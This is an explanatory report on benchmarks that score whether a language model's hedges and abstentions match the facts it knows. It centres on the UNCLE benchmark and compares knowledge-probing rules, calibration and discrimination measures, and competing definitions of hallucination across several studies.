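# Scoring whether a language model's expressed uncertainty matches what it knows

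## Knowing a fact and saying one is unsure

Large language models answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers often read just like their right ones. Researchers test models with factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly.

Some benchmarks also measure whether a model plainly states the facts it knows and expresses doubt about the rest. This requires a researcher to determine whether the model knows each fact and how confidently its answer states it, and neither is easy.

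### Questions, answers and hedges

The questions are nearly always closed-book. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses this term for questions that a model must answer without documents or a search engine. A correct answer must then come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model could search, a correct answer might show only that the search worked.

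Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a question going wrong in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The model could have replied that it did not know. Such a reply is an uncertainty expression, or hedge, which tells the reader that the model is unsure of a claim or lacks the answer. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark used as the main example here, gives "it is unclear whether" and "I am not sure" as typical wordings. The strongest form is abstention, where the model gives no answer. A weaker form is a guess marked as one ("I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July").

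Researchers classify abstentions and hedges differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups abstentions with low-confidence guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) counts abstentions separately, including replies that only ask for clarification, and looks for hedges in the remaining answers. It codes "I think" and "might" as hedges, but puts "likely" and "generally" in a middle class with ordinary flat statements. Many readers would take "likely" to express doubt, so a different word list would give somewhat different results for the same answers.

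The length of the answer also matters. A short-form answer is a brief reply to one question, such as how many minutes the film *V for Vendetta* lasts (132). A long-form answer is a paragraph that covers several things. For the same film, UNCLE includes a request for one paragraph giving the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these is an aspect, a checkable piece of information that the answer must contain. The model may get the running time right, name the wrong designer and express doubt about the awards, so a single verdict on the whole answer makes little sense. A hedge in a long answer must also identify what it applies to. A closing remark that some details may be inaccurate doesn't help the reader judge any particular claim. In *LoGU*, an earlier work on doubt in long answers, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore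 gave credit for "I do not know this person's birthday" but not for vague uncertainty about the person's early life.

In this kind of benchmark, a fact is known to a model if the model produces it correctly under knowledge probing, which means questioning the model repeatedly to see whether it answers correctly. A fact the model does not produce is unknown. The label depends on the model and the probe, so the same fact can be known for one model and unknown for another. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses "unknown" in a different sense, for questions that have no definite answer for anybody, such as what existed before the Big Bang. Kalai's birthday, by contrast, has a definite answer, which DeepSeek-V3 failed to produce.

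### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The usual word for a model's factual mistakes is "hallucination", which has at least two senses. In the broad sense, used by Yang and colleagues in LoGU, any factually incorrect statement is a hallucination. In the narrow sense, the statement must also sound confident. Kalai and colleagues use this sense when they write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which they treat as a special case of error. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps nearly the same definition. In the narrow sense, a wrong answer such as "it may have been 3 July, but I am not sure" is a mistake but not a hallucination.

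Researchers have not settled on a definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major research conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 said they had kept them separate in their own work. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

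If a model starts to hedge its wrong guesses, its hallucination rate falls under the narrow definition but stays the same under the broad one, even though the model has learned no new facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, regard this as a point in favour of the narrow definition. Under the broad definition, every error is a hallucination, so an unsure model can avoid the risk only by abstaining, and it then withholds many answers that would have been right. Under the narrow one, only confident errors count, so the model can offer its best guess with a warning, and the reader can check it. Yona and colleagues accept that a model could then score well by hedging everything, which would give the reader no signal.

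In the rest of this report, a *confident error* is a wrong statement made without any hedge. The opposite fault, expressing doubt about facts the model knows, is *over-hedging*.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's expressed doubt can be accurate on average and still be useless for judging a particular answer. Suppose a model attaches "60% sure" to every answer, and 60% of its answers are right. Its calibration, the agreement on average between stated confidence and the share of right answers, is perfect. But its discrimination, which is how well its doubt separates individual wrong answers from right ones, or unknown facts from known ones, is zero. Every answer carries the same label, so the reader can't tell which ones to distrust. Accepting every answer means accepting four wrong ones in ten, and rejecting them all means losing the six that are right.

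Good discrimination also doesn't guarantee good calibration. If a model says it is 95% sure of every right answer and 90% sure of every wrong one, its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but it is very badly calibrated because none of the answers it is 90% sure of are right.

Researchers often report discrimination as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model showed more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. A model that always says it is 60% confident scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

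Ordinary hedges carry no percentage, but researchers can still test whether they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Sadi and colleagues did this with five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released by Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia. They used 142 factual questions, each in a clear form and in a form with the key reference removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers coded the wording of the replies and did not ask the models how sure they were. Excluding abstentions, 24.7% of the wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of the right ones. The AUROC was 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%.

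So hedging was only weakly related to whether an answer was right, and 75.3% of the errors were confident errors. The high error rates were largely due to the design, since half of the prompts lacked information that the model needed. But the design doesn't explain the weak hedging, because even on the clear questions the models hedged only 22.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 8.2% of their right ones. A standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have removed some hedges. Because the comparison is between right and wrong answers, it does not show whether a model that gave a wrong answer would have given the right one on another try, which is the question that knowledge probing addresses.

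### Three models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy does not measure whether a model's expressed uncertainty matches what it knows. Three models face the same ten questions. The *guesser* knows and gives six of the answers, and answers the other four questions wrongly. The *matcher* knows and gives the same six, and says it is unsure about the other four. The *over-hedger* knows nine answers but gives only six, saying it is unsure about the other three and about the one it doesn't know. A grader that awards one point for each correct answer and nothing for anything else gives all three models six points.

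| Model | Answers it knows | Correct, stated plainly | Wrong, stated plainly | "Not sure" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| Matcher | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Over-hedger | 9 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |

Counting falsehoods identifies the guesser but doesn't distinguish the matcher from the over-hedger, whose results differ only in the first column. A researcher can't tell from their answers that the over-hedger could have answered three more questions, and has to probe the models to find out. The difference matters for improving the models, because the matcher needs more knowledge, while the over-hedger needs to use the knowledge it has.

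The case favors the matcher in one respect, because all four of the guesser's guesses are wrong. Real guesses are sometimes right, and then the guesser gets a higher accuracy score than the matcher, which is why Kalai and colleagues hold that accuracy grading rewards guessing.

### How the method took shape

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could learn to predict which questions it would answer correctly. Like other early work on what models know about their own knowledge, the study did not look at hedges. They put each trivia question to a model 30 times, with enough randomness in the output for the answers to vary, and used the share of correct answers to measure whether the model knew. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with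 the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict that share from the question alone.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. They carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a story-completion task not used in training, the AUROC was 0.606 and the predictions were far too low throughout.

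Kadavath and colleagues also saw that the extra output might be learning only which questions are hard for everyone, which would not be self-knowledge. To check, they took two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average probability of 0.463 to the questions that only it got right and 0.408 to those that only model B did. Model B gave 0.477 to its own set and 0.409 to model A's. The probabilities did reflect something particular to each model, but the gap was only about six percentage points. Users would never see these probabilities, and the test did not show whether the model's ordinary prose conveyed any of the same confidence.

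Long answers raised a different problem because they can be partly true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people. Starting from a machine-made draft, human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators checked every relevant fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and scored 58.3%. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

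This scheme made little allowance for doubt. Min and colleagues excluded cases where a model declined to write a biography, which ChatGPT did for 14.2% of the people, and they noted that a model could raise its score by abstaining more often or writing less. Within a biography, the scheme had no separate category for expressions of doubt. Of the 30 unsupported statements they examined from PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine, one was a remark that little information was available about the man in question. The annotators had marked it as an unsupported fact, although it is close to a hedge.

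In 2024, LoGU introduced grading hedges against what the model knows. Yang and colleagues named two faults, uncertainty suppression (the model rarely hedges) and uncertainty misalignment (it hedges in the wrong places, including on things it can answer), and devised a training method to reduce both. To judge a hedge, they turned the doubtful claim into a short question and asked the same model. For example, doubt about when a company was founded became "When was the company founded?" If the model failed to answer, the hedge counted as justified. This check would already distinguish the matcher from the over-hedger, because all four of the matcher's hedges would pass but only one of the over-hedger's would.

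It had two gaps. It tested knowledge only for hedged claims, so it did not separately count the unknown facts that a model stated without a hedge. Each model also chose what to put in its answer, so one might express doubt about a birthplace and another about a minor prize, and the two could not be compared fairly. UNCLE (2025) closed both gaps by fixing in advance the aspects that every answer must cover and also asking about each one in a short question. Every aspect is then labeled known or unknown for the model under test, whether or not the model hedged it.

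## Sorting facts into known and unknown

Yang and colleagues test whether a model knows an aspect in UNCLE, such as a film's producer, by asking it the short question five times and checking the answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts. They label the aspect known if at least one answer is right and unknown if all five are wrong. Every later judgment about the model's expressed uncertainty depends on these labels, and researchers who build similar tests define "known" very differently.

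### From one try to 170

Asking five times is useful only if the answers can vary. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, so the same question nearly always gets the same answer. At temperature 1 it picks at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Temperatures between 0 and 1 shift the chances toward the more probable tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes their chances to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

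UNCLE runs its probe at temperature 1 but collects the answers it grades at temperature 0, so the two can differ. If a model names the right producer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 70% of the time, five tries will include the right name 83% of the time, but the graded answer will normally contain the wrong one.

In LoGU, Yang and colleagues asked the model about each hedged claim only once. If the model gets a fact right half the time, a single try is equally likely to label that fact known or unknown.

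Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked the model each question ten times at temperature 1 and counted the question as known if the share of right answers met a threshold. They set the threshold at 100% by default, so a single wrong answer made the question unknown. They called the result the Idk ("I don't know") dataset. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, 45% of 11,313 trivia questions counted as known, compared with 25% of a set of real Google queries. Lowering the threshold makes more questions count as known. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a choice about risk, with a high threshold suiting an assistant that should answer only when it is very sure.

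A strict rule is also more sensitive to grading mistakes. Cheng and colleagues graded by searching each reply for the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on these questions. If such a grader wrongly rejected 2% of right answers at random, the all-of-ten rule would label 18% of perfectly known facts as unknown. The any-of-five rule is sensitive instead to wrong answers that the grader accepts, because one is enough to label an unknown fact as known.

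Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so they put four solved examples of the same kind before each question. Because the choice of examples affected the answer, they used ten different sets. With each set, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four grades.

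| Grade | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Example question (right answer) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
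| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues count the top three grades as known, reasoning that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. They also checked how well the grades predicted later answers. After further training on a natural mix of other facts, the model correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. The Unknown label therefore predicted later answers very well. The WeaklyKnown facts are harder to classify, because they count as known under any rule that requires only one right answer, but the model later got only about one in seven of them right.

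Researchers still use these grades. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sets aside HighlyKnown facts and measures how many a model loses during training, which would make little sense with facts the model got right only occasionally. The drawback is the number of answers that grading requires. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million to label their dataset for one model. UNCLE has a little over 20,000 short questions, so trying each one five times would take roughly 100,000 answers per model.

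The probes described so far keep the wording of the question fixed and ignore how many answers are wrong once enough are right. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, change both. They have another model write five differently worded questions about a claim, then sample two answers to each at temperature 0.5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. They require two supporting questions in case one gives the answer away, and tolerate two contradicting ones because some questions are too vague. By this rule, a base model with four billion parameters knew 79.4% of the claims in a set of replies written by volunteers. This figure is not comparable with the 64% in the top three grades of Gekhman and colleagues, because many of the claims in the volunteers' replies,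 such as that a haiku has three lines, are not trivia.

### What the any-of-five rule lets through

The choice of rule affects how likely a fact is to be labeled known. Suppose a model answers a short question correctly with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent because the model starts afresh each time. All five tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^5, so the any-of-five rule labels the fact known with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. The all-of-ten rule labels it known with probability *p*^10.

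| Chance of a right answer on each try | Known if asked once | Known under any-of-five | Known under all-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | about 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | about 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |

Under the any-of-five rule, a fact is more likely than not to be labeled known once the model gets it right about 13% of the time. "Known" in UNCLE therefore covers facts that the model never misses as well as many that it usually misses. The label is also unstable for facts the model rarely gets right. If the model gets a fact right one time in ten, two runs of the same probe will label it differently 48% of the time.

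An unknown label is more informative, but a model can still miss a fact on all five tries by chance. This happens 17% of the time for a fact that it gets right on 30% of tries. The all-of-ten rule has the opposite problem, because it usually labels a fact unknown even if the model gets it right 90% of the time.

Which rule is better depends on what the label is for. The any-of-five rule is a reasonable test of whether a model can produce a fact at all, and an unhedged claim about a fact the model missed five times in a row is hard to justify. The all-of-ten rule is a better guide to whether a reader can rely on the answer. The any-of-five rule more heavily penalizes a model for hedging on facts it usually gets wrong, because most facts that it gets right one time in five count as known, and hedging on a known fact counts as a fault.

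A researcher can also keep the counts and drop the label, since a single "unknown" label can hide large differences between questions. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had declined to answer when given documents. The study sampled more replies to the same questions and considered only those in which the model did answer. Few of these answers were right for many of the questions, but more than half were right for some, and nearly all were right for a few.

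Zhang and colleagues estimate *p*, the model's true success rate, from the number of right and wrong answers. They first assume that every value of *p* is equally likely, then update on the counts to get the probability that *p* is below some chosen level, such as one half. That probability is 89% after one right answer and four wrong ones, and 98% after five wrong answers. The two results are close, although the any-of-five rule would label the first fact known and the second unknown. They use the estimate to decide how much to reward a model in training for declining to answer.

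### When a guess is enough

All these rules treat a right answer as a sign of knowledge, which is a poor assumption when only a few answers are plausible. The film questions in UNCLE ask for the original language, among other things. A model that has never come across a certain film might guess English 60% of the time and French 10% of the time. It would then pass the any-of-five test 99% of the time if the film is in English and 41% of the time if it is in French. Blind guesses at somebody's birthday would pass only 1.4% of the time.

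A stricter threshold removes some of these lucky passes, but many remain when the model makes the same guess nearly every time. A model that says "English" 95% of the time for any film it doesn't recognize would pass even the all-of-ten test on about 60% of the unrecognized films that are in English. Repeating a question measures how consistent the answer is, but it can't show whether the model has learned something about this film or only about films in general.

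Gekhman and colleagues give the grades separately for each type of question, and the differences are large.

| Question | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it located in? | 56% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| Which language was it written in? | 59% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| What type of music does the artist play? | 3% | 45% | 25% | 26% |
| Where was the person born? | 5% | 24% | 19% | 53% |
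| Who performed it? | 10% | 12% | 11% | 68% |

Few facts are graded as unknown when a question has few plausible answers. Guessing can't fully explain this, because the name of a village or a book often indicates its country or language, and these facts are also among the easiest to learn. Guessing seems a more likely explanation for the results on musical genres. The model almost never got an artist's genre right with all ten sets of examples, but it got the genre right at least once for nearly three quarters of the artists. A model that guesses a likely genre and changes its guess when the examples change would produce roughly this pattern. Patchy knowledge would also produce it, so the grades can't distinguish between the two.

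One remedy is to measure the guesses directly. A researcher could ask for the original language of films that don't exist, record how often the model names each language, and count a fact as known only if the model does clearly better than guessing at those rates would. None of the probes above makes this correction. In UNCLE it would matter more for a film's language than for a list of awards, which is much harder to guess.

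### Questions that no model can answer

Invented films would also make good test questions in their own right. If an entity doesn't exist, no model can have learned anything about it, and the researcher can label the question unknown without any probing. The label is then the same for every model. (The open questions in *Knowledge of Knowledge* share this advantage, but they don't test whether a model has learned a particular fact.)

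Cheng and colleagues used 8,857 questions of this kind from ALCUNA, a benchmark about artificial entities created by altering the attributes of real ones. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. With no further training, the model declined 92% of these questions. With the same instruction, it declined only 54% of the trivia questions that the ten-answer probe had labeled unknown, and 55% of the unknown Google queries.

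The model was far better at declining questions about invented things than about real things it didn't know. The most likely reason is that an invented entity is entirely unfamiliar, whereas a question about a real thing usually contains names that appeared often in the model's training data, even if the model never learned the fact in question. A test with only invented entities would have greatly overstated how well this model declines questions it can't answer. It would also have missed over-hedging, because a model that declines every question would get a perfect score.

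Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts as their unknown examples, which would have saved a great deal of probing. They decided against it because a model might not treat made-up facts the same way as real ones. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that this caution was justified.

### Asking again in other words

A model that fails on one wording of a question may succeed on another. Kim and colleagues use this to classify wrong answers. They take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again with different wording, instructions and temperatures, but without adding hints.

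Formally, let *c*₀ be the original prompt and *V*(*Q*) the set of all the other conditions for question *Q*. Each reply is exactly one of three things: correct, an expression of doubt, or a wrong answer stated as fact. If the reply to *c*₀ is correct, the question needs no further label. Otherwise it gets one of these:

- **Some wording corrects it.** The reply is correct under at least one condition in *V*(*Q*).
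- **The model voices doubt.** No reply is correct under any condition, but at least one expresses doubt.
- **No wording corrects it.** Every reply, including the one to *c*₀, is a wrong answer stated as fact.

Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion" for an error that rewording can correct. The term comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. The researchers call an error that no rewording corrects a "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. They count both kinds of error as hallucinations, but not expressions of doubt.

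Because of the order of the rules, over-hedging can be scored as hallucination. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the formal rule puts the question in the "some wording corrects it" group and counts it as a hallucination, although the model never asserted anything false. The rules also require no further testing of questions the model got right at first, so lucky guesses on them go unnoticed.

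To apply the scheme, Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open-weight models, on questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used AI to help write 30 paraphrases of each question and combined these with several instructions and five sampling settings. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The labels were also more stable than the answers. Under different sampling settings, Llama gave identically worded replies only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

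A paraphrase might correct an error by hinting at the answer. To test this, Kim and colleagues measured how much replacing the original question with a paraphrase changed the probability of the right answer. The average change was close to zero, both for questions where some paraphrase corrected the error and for those where none did. Hints are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have guessed correctly by luck. A guess that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a 79% chance in thirty.

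Luck is a concern here because the models answered only a small share of the paraphrases correctly for most of the corrected questions. For the median question in this group, Gemma gave the right answer to 17% of the paraphrases and Llama to 13%. If each of five tries at temperature 1 had Llama's 13% chance of success, the any-of-five rule would classify such a fact as known about half the time.

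Kim and colleagues describe the share of errors that no wording corrects as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. The true share can't be higher than the measured one, because trying more paraphrases may turn up a right answer and remove a question from this group, but can never put one back. This bound assumes that every right answer shows knowledge, but lucky guesses also remove questions from the group.

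They also tested two versions of the instructions. One only asked for an answer, and the other also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The shares below are of all questions that the models failed at first, with ten paraphrases.

| Instructions | No wording corrects it | Some wording corrects it | The model voices doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
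| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The invitation moved nearly all the errors that no wording corrects into the doubt column. The first and last columns together contain the questions that the models never got right under any condition, and their combined share hardly changed, falling from 0.38 to 0.36. The models could answer about as many questions as before, but they now expressed doubt on nearly all the others. The 0.04 is therefore no longer a bound on unreachable knowledge, because the models never got the questions in the doubt column right either.

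The label behind the 0.32 requires only one expression of doubt under any condition, so a model may have asserted a wrong answer nine times and said "I don't know" once. Because a single right answer takes precedence over any amount of doubt, the table also can't show whether the invitation led the models to decline questions they could have answered.

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers or patterns in the model's internal activity. They score replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a hallucination is more likely. Without the invitation, their average score was 0.61 for voiced doubt, 0.54 for errors that no wording corrects, and 0.43 for errors that some wording corrects. With the invitation, the averages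 were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.42. The detectors were therefore best at flagging replies that already voiced doubt. They missed half of the errors that no wording corrects and that the model still asserted after the invitation. Scores varied widely between the seven detectors, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the averages are a poor guide to any single detector.

The type of signal a detector uses explains some of this. Detectors that use the wording of the answer did best on voiced doubt and worst on errors that no rewording of the question corrects, because those answers contain no hedge. Among the detectors based on uncertainty, those that use internal activity caught these errors best. The divide was even sharper for correction. Without the invitation, methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the detected errors that some rewording corrects, but only 3.9% of those that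 no rewording corrects. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the latter. This is good evidence that the labels mark a real difference, because the methods were given only the original question and many of them don't use paraphrases at all.

Few researchers check whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 40% defined a hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as text that departs from a given source, and 4% as text that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. About 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of these, 11% of the total, had never tested whether another wording would remove the error. Yet 19 of the 24 authors surveyed said that lacking a fact and misapplying it is an important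 distinction between types of hallucination.

### Facts that are stored but not produced

Paraphrased questions show that a model may know a fact even when it answers a question about it incorrectly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess, with ten questions per fact and eight answers per question at temperature 1.

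Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored, or "encoded", the fact. One gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and has it continue the text. The other gives it the same text followed by a direct question. Both resemble the conditions in which the model probably saw the fact during training. Four other questions test whether the model knows the fact without this context. Two follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The last four are multiple-choice versions.

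For each question *q*, let *g*(*q*) be the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) is above one half for at least one of the two storage questions. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) is above one half for all four unaided questions. This test for knowledge is far stricter than UNCLE's any-of-five rule. If a model gets a fact right 30% of the time, UNCLE's rule has an 83% chance of labeling the fact known, but the model has about a 94% chance of failing each of the four unaided questions.

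Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When they could write out some reasoning before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

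Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would appear to encode 99% of the facts and know only 72%, even though it did equally well on both tests. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but the headline figures probably overstate the gap. Requiring four passes also makes small differences look bigger, which affects the comparison between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

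Other results are stronger evidence that models store facts they can't always recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74% when it was reversed. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could often recognize an answer that they couldn't produce. Reasoning before answering also helped mainly when the fact was already stored. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Since these facts take only one step to state, the models are unlikely to have worked most of them out from other knowledge.

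Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely after Wikipedia with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who followed individual questions, while Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance. Both results can be true if a new wording leads a model to answer some questions correctly that it had missed, and to miss about as many that it had answered correctly. This is a reason to vary the wording when labeling individual facts, even if it makes no difference to a model's average score.

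In a test of expressed doubt, "unknown" should mean only that the model doesn't produce the fact when asked, even if most such facts are stored somewhere in the model. Whether a fact is stored matters to a developer, since a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a stored one may only need better recall. It matters much less for judging doubt. If a reader asks which band first played at the Boardwalk and gets the wrong name, the model should have hedged, whether or not it could have completed the Wikipedia sentence.

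On this reading, the probe has to match the conditions under which the model gives its graded answers. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only with reasoning. If a researcher probes a model without reasoning and then grades answers it wrote with reasoning, the model will be able to state many of the facts labeled unknown. If only the probe allows reasoning, the model would look underconfident, because it would hedge on facts it could recall only in the probe. UNCLE also has a mismatch, because a model that can state a fact in reply to the probe's direct question may not produce it when writing a whole paragraph.

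## Fixing the question and reading the answer for doubt

A probe can establish which facts a model knows, but a grader can score the model's doubt about a fact only if that fact appears in its answer. Open requests like those in LoGU don't ensure this. Yang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, for biographies, which averaged 17.7 right and 27.9 wrong claims each. After the model was trained to express doubt, its biographies averaged 12.3 right claims, 6.5 wrong ones and 6.3 hedged ones, and its accuracy on unhedged claims rose from 38.8% to 65.4%.

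Errors fell by 21.4 per biography, so even if every hedge replaced an error, hedging would explain less than a third of the drop. Much of the rest probably came from writing less, since the average biography shrank from about 401 tokens to 256. A grader can't tell whether the model left out a detail because it was uncertain or because it wrote about something else instead.

Hedges in free-form answers are just as hard to compare. Yang and colleagues sorted them by topic and found that models that were only instructed to express doubt tended to hedge on broad matters, such as a person's early life. Trained models hedged on more specific matters, with dates accounting for 26% of the hedges from Mistral and 39% of those from Llama 3. A model can also hedge only on trivial details.

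### A request that names the aspects

UNCLE removes this freedom by naming the aspects in the request. Yang and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata, which stores them as triples of an entity, a property and a value, such as the film *V for Vendetta*, "duration" and 132 minutes. They sampled entities according to how many properties Wikidata lists for them, a rough measure of how well documented an entity is. They then used the properties that appeared most often in the sample as aspects. A rare property would apply to only a few entities and make comparisons noisy.

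Yang and colleagues also reviewed the top-ranked properties by hand, because frequency alone would have kept some useless ones. They removed properties that didn't suit a short question or were too difficult or unimportant, such as a film's IMDb ID number, and checked the wording of the short questions. This screening makes the benchmark more like what people ask, but it also removes facts that models would almost certainly not know. The share of unknown facts in UNCLE therefore depends partly on this selection and is not an estimate of how much a model knows in general.

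The arXiv version contains 1,066 entities in five domains.

| Domain | Entities | Questions | Some of the aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 319 | 1,275 | Date and place of birth, citizenship |
| Companies | 264 | 896 | Date of establishment, founders, chief executive |
| Films | 236 | 754 | Genre, director, duration |
| Astronomical objects | 171 | 642 | Mass, radius, orbital period |
| Diseases | 76 | 365 | Symptoms, examination, possible treatments |
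| Total | 1,066 | 3,932 | |

The 3,932 questions are probably the requests for paragraphs. The abstract of the paper's first version reported about 4,000 such requests and more than 20,000 short questions, which fits a design with several requests per entity and up to six aspects per request.

The entry for *V for Vendetta* has one paragraph request with six aspects, six matching short questions, and these reference answers:

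| Aspect | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Duration | 132 minutes |
| Original language | English |
| Production designer | Owen Paterson |
| Producer | Joel Silver, Grant Hill, Lilly Wachowski, Lana Wachowski |
| Distribution format | Video on demand |
| Award received | Saturn Award for Best Actress |

Every model has to cover the same six aspects, so a model can't improve its score by adding hedges about things nobody asked for. But all six count equally, even though a reader may care much more about the producer than about the distribution format. The request also reads more like a form to fill in than an ordinary question, so it doesn't test which details a model would mention unprompted.

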